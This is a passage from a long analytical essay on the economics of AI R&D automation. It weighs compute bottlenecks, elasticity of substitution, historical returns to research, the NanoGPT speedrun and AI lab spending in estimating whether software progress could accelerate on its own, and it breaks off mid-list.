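Readers discussing Davidson's note online raised another objection to the low-σ formula. Since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers working on frontier AI has grown by perhaps three or four. If compute and researchers were hard to substitute for each other, the relative shortage of researchers should have become a severe bottleneck by now.

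Suppose the ratio of compute to labour has risen 100,000-fold since 2012 and ρ is −0.4. If labour and compute mattered equally in 2012, 1% more compute today would speed up progress by only about 0.01%. That is hard to believe, given the enormous sums laboratories spend on more compute. If the two instead matter equally today, hiring more researchers in 2012 would have achieved almost nothing, which is also hard to believe.

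Davidson accepted that this counts against the simple formula and took it as further reason to put ρ above −0.2. But he thought a different version of the bottleneck could survive. What researchers need may be experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If a useful experiment has to use 1% as much compute as the largest run, the number a laboratory can afford is

E = 100 × (total compute) / (compute of the largest run).

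If both kinds of compute grow tenfold, E stays the same. Davidson guessed that E has stayed flat or fallen a little over the past decade, while labour has grown about a hundredfold, or about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and falling average quality. If labour grows tenfold relative to E, with a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights at the start, the effect of 1% more labour falls from 0.5% to about 0.29%. Experiments become a tighter limit, but researchers are still worth hiring. Davidson called this roughly realistic.

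Davidson argues against the sceptics that if large experiments were the true limit, their growing scarcity should have slowed algorithmic progress over the past ten years, and he sees no such slowdown. This argument isn't decisive, because growth in the research workforce could have hidden the effect.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a stronger version of Chan and colleagues' reverse case, in which a laboratory has fewer or slower researchers. It argues that anyone who expects such a laboratory to make much less progress should expect one with far more and faster researchers to make correspondingly more.

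But the speed-up from adding labour matches the slowdown from cutting it only in the Cobb–Douglas case. With α at 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth slows progress by a factor of 3.2, and raising it tenfold speeds progress up by the same factor. If ρ is −0.4, the same cut slows progress by a factor of 4.1, while the same increase speeds it up by a factor of only 2.4. So someone who believes in a bottleneck would predict a steep slowdown at the weak laboratory.

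Defenders of the thought experiment reply that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of extra labour started to fade at exactly the level laboratories have now. It would be less strange if laboratories choose their own balance, since a company that can buy both researchers and chips will tend to spend on each until neither is much better value than the other. Davidson similarly notes that laboratories pay very high salaries and still want more chips, which suggests that neither input is a hard limit at present. Both would be near the balanced point where the formula starts, and the formula then applies to a sharp rise in labour alone.

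### Experiments that have to run in series

A laboratory with plenty of chips may still have to wait for experiments that must run one after another. Suppose an idea needs five week-long experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. The experiments take five weeks however many chips or researchers the laboratory has. If people spend another five weeks thinking between experiments, instant thinking would only cut the project from ten weeks to five, which is another case of Amdahl's law.

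In the online discussion, Davidson said the argument from the growth of compute doesn't address this bottleneck, because the limit is the number of experiments that can be run one after another each day, not the amount of compute. He sketched a formula in which gains are nearly proportional to research effort at first and then fade, making a tenfold speed-up very hard to reach. He doubted the formula because, in other sciences, it would imply that expanding research eventually becomes pointless, which he thinks has never happened. It also needs a carefully chosen constant to make today's researchers very useful but much better ones nearly useless.

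Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models allow for duplicated work but wrongly assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, without end. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers work on it, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

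He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. Better tools raise the ceiling. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

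Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and logs directly. But copies also share biases, which makes a million of them less useful than a million different people. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find out when extra agents start duplicating work. Almost nobody has studied this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

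### When progress accelerates on fixed compute

So far the formula has described how big a speed-up is at one moment. To find out whether progress keeps accelerating, it has to go into the growth equation dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β), where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort. In the Cobb–Douglas case, R combines labour L and experimental compute C:

R = L^α · C^(1−α).

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A and C stays constant. R is then proportional to A^α, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλ−β). The growth rate rises as A rises if αλ is greater than β. Because the returns to research, r, equal λ/β, this condition is

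α·r > 1.

If α is one third, r must be above 3 for the process to keep accelerating. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the labour, but research effort rises by only 26% because compute hasn't grown. It takes three doublings of efficiency to double research effort, so each doubling of cumulative effort has to bring more than three. With α at 0.5, r must be above 2, and with Greenblatt's 0.55, above about 1.8.

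These thresholds are demanding. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published estimates of the returns to software research, with central values between 0.8 and 4. Some of these estimates already allow for fixed compute, so multiplying them by α would count the compute shortage twice.

If σ is below 1, the condition gets harder to meet as progress continues. The fixed α is replaced by labour's current share, α·u^ρ / (α·u^ρ + 1 − α), which falls as labour outgrows compute. If α starts at 0.5, r is 3 and ρ is −0.4, acceleration ends when labour's share drops to one third, after efficiency has improved 5.7-fold. (That this equals the ceiling on speed is a coincidence.) Epoch AI claims that a σ of 0.7 would end the acceleration within one order of magnitude. It doesn't show the calculation, and Davidson couldn't find the claim's origin, but the claim fits these values.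 It doesn't fit some others, since acceleration ends after about a 16-fold improvement if r is 4, and after a 32-fold improvement if r is 3 and ρ is −0.2.

Fixed compute may also go further as algorithms improve, because each experiment gets cheaper. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run 2^ε times as many useful experiments. The condition becomes

r · (α + ε(1 − α)) > 1.

If experiments can stay at a fixed level of capability, ε is 1, α doesn't matter, and r only has to exceed 1. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, ε is 0 and the condition is α·r > 1 again. With α at one third and ε at 0.5, r must exceed 1.5. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion with constant hardware is therefore about ε. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines this constant-hardware case.

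Real laboratories will probably keep adding chips. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant rate, and estimates how much automation speeds up progress when there is no self-sustaining acceleration. In the Cobb–Douglas model, if human labour grew as fast as compute until AI took over all the research, and α·r is below 1, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at 1/(1 − α·r) times its old value. The growth rate doubles if α·r is 0.5, and becomes five times as high if α·r is 0.8. So researchers who agree that progress cannot explode on fixed compute can still disagree widely about how fast progress will be.

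### What a simulation of the feedback loop predicts

Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought starts when an AI company automates all of its research. They assume that for each human researcher the company gets 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. Compute then stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. The model uses the Cobb–Douglas formula and runs many times with different values for four inputs:

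| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when automation begins | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| α·r at that point | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| α·λ, the effect of extra parallel labour on pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The first input comes mostly from people's judgements. Five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become two to 20 times as fast, with an average of five, which Davidson and Houlden convert to ten times for software. When asked about each source of the gain separately, the researchers gave answers that imply 28 times. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives about 15, because the 30-fold gain in speed multiplies progress by 5.5 and the 30-fold gain in numbers multiplies it by only 2.8 after allowing for duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly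 because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

Forethought's median of 1.2 for α·r corresponds to an α of 0.5 and an r of 2.4. At these values, progress accelerates at first, but only slightly. With α·λ at 0.3, the second doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the first. A doubling in this model is an improvement equivalent to having twice as many copies of the AI, and Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months.

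The results are as follows:

| Amount of AI progress at the recent pace | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall AI progress. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, but in the simulation all progress comes from software, so three years' worth of overall progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress in that year.

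These predictions depend mainly on the initial speed-up and less on the feedback loop. If software progress stayed at its starting speed for a year, Forethought's range for that speed would give a 60% chance of at least three years' progress and a 17% chance of at least ten. The full simulation, which includes the feedback loop, gives 57% and 18%. The figures are close because progress accelerates in some runs and slows down in others, and over the first year the two roughly cancel. The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly surveys and rough calculations.

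Someone who accepts the manufacturing figure would reject most of that range. With a ρ of −0.4 and an α of 0.5, no amount of labour speeds up software more than 5.7 times, and more than 60% of Forethought's range lies above that. At these values, a 900-fold rise in labour would bring a one-off 4.8-fold speed-up and reduce labour's share to about 6%, so further acceleration would require an r above 16.

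Forethought may also allow too little for fixed compute. Its median for α·r comes from historical data on how fast efficiency improved compared with the number of researchers. Compute was growing too, so Forethought reduces its estimate at this step from 4 to 3. The simulation's own formula suggests a bigger cut: with α at 0.5, if compute had grown as fast as labour, holding it fixed would halve the return. With that cut and the same later adjustments, the median would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow from the start. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that laboratories haven't been able to run many more of the large experiments that matter most, and that improvements made after the main training run depend less on experiments.

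Davidson and Houlden also tried two variations. In one, training runs have to get shorter as progress speeds up, so developers use some of the efficiency gains to train faster, which hardly changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year then rises to 32%, although they think this is partly because they chose more optimistic values for the starting returns and the distance to the limits. They don't have much confidence in the exact numbers, and they warn that smooth trends don't allow for a sudden new approach or a sudden end to the current one.

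### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Models like Forethought's measure research labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each unit of compute produces on those tasks, so it rises when AI does them better as well as when it uses less compute.

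He shows that self-sustaining acceleration needs AI both to get cheaper to run and to learn new tasks. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks it can't do hold up the rest. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work and gains no extra labour overall. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1.

How much the remaining human tasks limit research depends on σ, which here measures how easily one research task can replace another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and has unlimited compute. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportion, total research capacity rises at most tenfold, as under Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, capacity could rise about 370-fold. In his model, AI never automates every task, but acceleration can still sustain itself if the human share of tasks shrinks fast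 enough.

To estimate the return on efficiency, he compares two growth rates. The cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding savings from better hardware, while research staff at leading laboratories grow by a factor of about 2.4. This means efficiency doubles about 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff, which is just above the threshold.

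Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then looks at how long people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. If research work has the same spread of task lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. This gives a return on capability of 3.45, far above the threshold.

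That figure depends on METR's tasks resembling real research. METR built them to have clear goals and scores, whereas a researcher may spend months on a question without knowing what a good answer would look like. If such work makes up a larger share of long research tasks than of METR's tests, AI with a longer horizon would automate less research than Tadepalli assumes.

Tadepalli drew values for all the inputs 200,000 times from the ranges in the published evidence. The returns to capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only capability's did in 37%, only efficiency's did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, as it was in 80% of the draws. Uncertainty about the pace of efficiency gains accounts for 45%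 of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined.

His model leaves out experimental compute, and its return on efficiency, 1.07, is only slightly above 1. Suppose experiments had half the weight in research and laboratories had increased experimental compute as fast as staff. With that compute fixed, the return would fall to about 0.5, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needed. On the other hand, the model treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher only as more efficient at tasks it could already do. If such judgement let a laboratory learn much more from each experiment, progress on the same chips could be faster than the model allows.

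## Historical data on how fast research returns fall

Economists estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing a technology's rate of improvement by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Both rates are hard to measure because economists have to decide what counts as an improvement and who was working on the technology.

### Chips, crops and medicine

The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity by dividing each field's yearly progress by its number of researchers. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a typical researcher's wage, so when a firm hires less able people at lower pay, this number rises by less than the firm's headcount.

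"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, but keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by the same factor.

The value of r for chips is high, although people often cite these data as proof that research has poor returns. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5. Forethought cites similar values for the cost of computing (about 7 over the long run, and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022) but warns that they may be somewhat too high. So r can stay well above 1 even as new ideas get much harder to find. If chips could do all the research on chips, with no factories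 or experiments to wait for, an r of 5 would be more than enough for progress to accelerate.

Returns to research look much lower for crops. Average yields of the crops in the study rose by 16% between 1973 and 1982, or less than 2% a year. If research effort grew by 5% a year over the same period, r would be about 0.3.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life saved. Research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 to 25.3, depending on the disease. For the whole US economy, they concluded that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

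### Objections to the measurements

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, objected to nearly every step of the paper's argument, including its unit of progress. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips now gain so many more each year. We can't tell from the transistor data which is right. Guzey and colleagues also point out that Bloom et al. measure progress as percentage growth for chips and crops, but as extra years of life for medicine.

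They also doubt the count of researchers, and show how four cumulative adjustments could eliminate the 18-fold increase. The last column of the table converts each count into r.

| Adjustment | Change in researchers, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 times as many | 5 |
| Leave out research on things other than semiconductors | 8 times as many | 7 |
| Leave out semiconductor research that doesn't help chip density | 4 times as many | 11 |
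| Allow for talented people moving to software | No change | No finite value |
| Allow for firms getting older and slower | Half as many | No meaningful value |

Bloom and colleagues had reported the first adjustment themselves. The others are suppositions, and Guzey and colleagues find it implausible that the true number of researchers stayed constant.

The adjustment for talent is the largest, and it matters because wages may measure ability poorly. In 1976, Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, while the average man with a four-year degree earned about $20,500. If Wozniak was worth ten ordinary engineers, dividing spending by wages would miss nearly all of the difference.

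The figure for the whole economy has a different problem, because it relies on a measure that can fall while technology improves. That measure is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. In the US it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

Bloom and his co-authors defend a narrower claim in their reply, which Guzey and colleagues print. They say that ideas have no natural unit, so they study whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If a field needs exponentially more research just to improve linearly, that strengthens their point. They also ask whether anyone believes that the same number of equally good researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 and in 2005.

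This defends the direction of the result well, but a forecast of AI progress depends on its size. The critics' adjustments to the chip data all raise r, so if they are right, the best-known evidence for falling returns gives even less support to the view that AI progress will fizzle out. Correcting other errors would lower r. Better laboratory equipment and discoveries in neighbouring fields also helped chipmakers, and r would fall if these were counted as inputs because measured research effort would grow faster.

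Critics also object that studies of single fields can't show what happens when a new field replaces an old one. A study of vacuum tubes, for example, would have found falling returns and missed the transistor. Nicholas Bloom has said that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear.

### Estimates for software

Software is more relevant to the question about AI. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the growth equation from Jones's model to several kinds of program and compared methods for doing so. The simplest method, which Bloom and colleagues used, is to divide one growth rate by the other. It gives only a rough answer and works best when both rates are steady.

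Progress in software is often uneven. Since 2013, Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has needed less and less computing power to play at a given level. Most of the gains were small, but efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues therefore treat progress as partly random, with a steady drift, small fluctuations and occasional jumps. They find the values of the equation's parameters that make the observed history most likely. Where data are scarce, they start from a prior guess about the parameters and revise it using the data.

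Forethought lists the central estimates from this work and related work at Epoch AI:

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing needed to play at a given level | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | Efficiency of the solving programs | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computing needed to train an image-recognition model | 1.4 |
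| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | Efficiency of the solving programs | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for chess isn't significantly below 1. So it's unclear in both fields whether progress would accelerate or slow down if software did its own research.

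These ranges also assume a particular measure of effort. For chess, effort could mean the people working on the leading programs, or everyone working on programs that play games. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing. Suppose a program's efficiency and the narrow group both grow by 30% a year, while the broad group grows by 10%. Then r is 1 if effort means the narrow group and 3 if it means the broad one.

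Erdil and colleagues found that the data often can't show which measure of effort is right. In many cases, no measure explains the history significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Nobody believes that assumption, so the result shows how little we can learn about r from a short series of improvements.

### The case for an r above 1 in AI

In their 2025 Forethought paper on automated AI research, Eth and Davidson say r for AI software is probably above 1 now. They give computer vision the most weight among the fields in the table because it is closest to frontier AI. Efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, so an r of 1.4 implies that research effort doubled roughly every year. According to Forethought, preliminary work at Epoch AI suggests r for language models is at least as high.

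As a rough check, Eth and Davidson look at algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates in the US grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution. The median is also fragile here because close to half of the types barely improved. If slightly more of them had stagnated, the median improvement and r would both have been about zero.

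Eth and Davidson then argue that even the better estimates leave out important gains. The vision data cover only the computing needed to train a model. Developers have also improved models after the main training run and made them run faster, and these gains multiply with the gains in training. Eth and Davidson guess that including them could up to double r. Newer models can also do things that older ones couldn't do at all, which they think could plausibly double r again. Their best guess is an r of about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing.

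The two doublings are judgements, and they are fair only if the count of researchers includes the people who made the extra gains. If a separate, fast-growing group of engineers worked on improvements after training, counting its results but not its effort would make r too high.

For language models, estimates of r vary widely. Forethought cites an estimate that the computing needed to train them to a given level halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. An informal estimate has the cost of running them halving every 3.6 months, although that includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on six months for both kinds of efficiency. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth at leading laboratories, a factor of 2.4 a year, halving times of eight, six and 3.6 months give r values of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.6. Tadepalli's own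 estimate is 1.07. The three calculated values aren't proper estimates, because the periods behind the figures don't match, but they show how much r depends on which kind of progress one counts.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the same software studies to conclude that progress does not sustain its own acceleration. This sounds like the opposite of Eth and Davidson's conclusion because Cunningham and colleagues describe research by a fixed number of people, while Eth and Davidson consider software that adds to the research effort as it improves.

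### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The model has 124 million parameters and must reach a loss (a measure of its errors in predicting text) of 3.28 on a standard collection of web pages, which is about as good as the smallest version of GPT-2. Contestants use a machine with eight H100 chips, so the gains in speed can't come from faster hardware.

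The baseline time comes from the contest's own list, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, and the times from June 2026 come from Wang (2026).

| Date | Record | Speed compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| Early June 2026 | 79.7 seconds | 34 times |
| By 11 June 2026 | 77.34 seconds | 35 times |

The record time halved about five times in just over two years, or once every 4.8 months on average. If equal percentage gains were getting harder to find, later halvings should have taken longer than earlier ones.

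Progress in the NanoGPT speedrun shows some sign of slowing. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks down the gains from one stretch of the contest. At that pace, halving the record would take about nine months, roughly twice the average for the whole contest. The estimated savings total 28 seconds, or about 20% of the record, so the record was between two and three minutes and most of the improvement since 2024 had already happened.

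Contestants also needed many separate changes to get that 20%. The breakdown lists 16, and the biggest saved about four seconds each. Changes to the model and its training saved about 19 of the 28 seconds, and better engineering saved the other nine. The June 2026 improvement, from a project that uses AI to do AI research, cut the record by 3%. Halving the time again would take 23 improvements of that size.

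This is weak evidence about r, however, because record times don't show how many people were competing, how long they worked or how many ideas failed. Contestants may have lost interest during the slow stretch, or worked much harder for smaller gains.

A bigger problem is deciding how much earlier work to count. If r were 1, a 35-fold gain would mean that contestants put in 34 times as much effort as went into the 45-minute baseline. If r were 2, they would have put in about five times as much. Neither is believable if the baseline effort includes everything that thousands of people had done on language models in the years before the contest. More likely, the baseline left out much of what the field already knew, and many gains came from applying it. For example, Flash Attention 3, which saved about three seconds, is published software that other researchers wrote. Counting only the contestants'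 own effort would give a much lower r, but would leave out the work of the people whose ideas they borrowed.

### What a small target can show

The speedrun shows that many small changes can add up to a very large gain, even on fixed hardware and a narrow task. Most of that gain seems to be algorithmic progress. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* used AI systems to estimate how many calculations each record-holding run needed. The number fell roughly in step with training time, which suggests that fuller use of the chips played a fairly small part.

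Some of the improvements also work outside the contest. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said he could match the original GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Many of the latest improvements to his code came from the speedrun. Algorithms account for only part of this roughly 600-fold fall in cost. By his figures, the number of chip-hours fell about 220-fold, each chip-hour cost less than half as much, and a modern chip does far more in an hour.

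Neither project shows that the same changes would help a model thousands of times larger. Speedrunners also have to keep cutting the time to reach the same loss and get no credit for giving a model new abilities, whereas frontier laboratories can change their target.

Testing is also unusually cheap. At Karpathy's price of about $24 an hour for the machine, a full run cost about $18 when the contest began and costs about 50 cents at the June 2026 record. The contest is the most favourable case for the argument that better algorithms will relieve a shortage of experimental compute, because contestants never have to test their ideas on a bigger model. Cheap tests also suit AI agents, although Prime Intellect found that the agents tune and combine known methods well but struggle to come up with new ones.

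### Inputs that grew together

The historical estimates share a weakness that better counts of researchers wouldn't fix, which is that researchers' means of running experiments also improved. As the number of AI researchers grew, so did the computing power they used for experiments, which Erdil and colleagues name as one of the inputs that a study of software can easily miss. Chip researchers got better equipment as well as more colleagues. Even in the speedrun, where the machine stayed the same, contestants could run more experiments as the runs got shorter.

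Suppose a field's researchers and its experimental compute both double every year, and its efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year. Doubling research effort alone would bring 1.4 doublings of efficiency if the researchers caused all the progress, but none if the compute did. Both explanations fit the history perfectly. Their predictions differ only for a period when research effort grows and compute doesn't, which is the kind of period forecasters want to know about.

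## Historical data on whether compute or ideas limited AI research

One way to separate the effects of researchers and experimental compute is to look at how AI companies divide their budgets between people and chips as prices change. Another is to look at how much compute the experiments behind past discoveries used, which the papers introducing them usually report.

### What AI companies spend on research

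In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. OpenAI spread its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the full research cost for 2024 was $2 billion. It combines training and research into $5 billion of R&D compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models. Investors received the documents behind these figures in September 2024, so the figures include a forecast for the rest of the year.

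Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
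| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and final runs' share of MiniMax's spending drops to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often, for instance while people fix failed jobs.

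Spending has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of total compute for 2026, which Epoch AI says is roughly triple its 2025 budget.

OpenAI reportedly paid about $700 million in salaries in 2024. Compute made up 59% of its combined spending on compute and salaries if we count only the $1 billion of research compute, and 88% if we count all $5 billion. Both percentages would be lower if we also counted the company shares that employees received.

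### Why a large compute bill doesn't prove a bottleneck

A company that wants the most research for its money will buy chips until another dollar of compute adds as much research as another dollar of salary. At that point, compute's share of the budget equals its weight in the substitution formula.

That weight describes the effect of small changes from the present balance of labour and compute, but forecasters want to know about very large ones. Suppose labour rises 100-fold while compute stays fixed, and labour's weight is one third. Research then speeds up about 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, 4.6-fold if σ is 1, and 2.3-fold if σ is 0.71. The company's current budget is consistent with all three values.

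We can infer σ from how the budget split between compute and people changes when prices change. When chips get cheaper, a company that can easily use them in place of people will buy so many more that compute takes up a larger share of its budget. A company that needs chips and people in fixed proportion will spend a smaller share on compute.

### What wages and chip prices imply

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this reasoning to make a first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in total, each covering one company in one year. Their equation is

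ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant,

where C is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with a σ of 2 will use 100 times as much compute per employee. A company with a σ of 0.5 will use about three times as much, and a company with a σ of 0 won't change the ratio at all.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies increased their compute per employee so much that their spending on compute still rose relative to their spending on wages. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allowed for errors in the data. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so fixed compute would not prevent self-sustaining acceleration, which would only require returns to research, r, above 1.

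They then tried a version like Davidson's, based on how many frontier-sized experiments a company can afford. They estimated a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that research needs people and experiments in fixed proportion.

The answer reverses because compute got cheaper while frontier-sized experiments got more expensive. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger, so a frontier-sized experiment costs 100 times as much. Suppose also that the company uses 1,000 times as much research compute per employee. If raw compute is what matters, the company responded to a tenfold fall in price with a 1,000-fold increase in use, so σ is 3. If the number of frontier-sized experiments is what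 matters, it can run exactly as many per employee as before despite the 100-fold rise in price, so σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ for raw compute | σ for frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
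| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is an important exception. After they first posted their work online, a reader pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the price of useful compute had fallen further than they assumed. They recalculated with algorithmic efficiency doubling every eight months, and σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is about one standard error below 1, so it is consistent with the Cobb–Douglas formula that Greenblatt uses, in which σ equals 1. Even if frontier-sized experiments aren't necessary, the evidence that labour easily replaces compute depends on leaving out algorithmic progress that probably made experiments cheaper.

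### Doubts about the data

The research compute figures are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on the final training runs of its released models. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

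This is a particular problem for the frontier-experiments version, because a fixed ratio means the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. The data therefore can't show a company running fewer experiments as they get more expensive. Any shift from experiments towards people could only show up as faster hiring.

It also weakens the authors' main reason for preferring that version when they first posted the results. They argued that if only raw compute mattered, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ much. But their research compute is their training compute divided by three, so adding training compute would explain most of the variation regardless of what researchers need. They acknowledged at the time that the argument wasn't conclusive, and they don't choose between the two versions in the paper.

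The other data have problems too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. One reader calculated that the method put OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that an error this large doesn't affect σ as long as it is unrelated to relative prices.

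The study also treats all employees as equally skilled and fast, so Davidson's objection to the manufacturing estimates applies here. Wage data can't show whether much better researchers would need fewer experiments.

Better records exist, but they are private. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask AI companies to publish how they divide R&D spending between people, data, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers.

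### Giving compute its share of the credit

Estimates of r that count researchers as the only research input attribute to them gains that extra experiments made possible. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this makes self-sustaining acceleration look much less likely.

They used OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. The correction works as follows:

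1. If researchers get all the credit, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Progress would accelerate.
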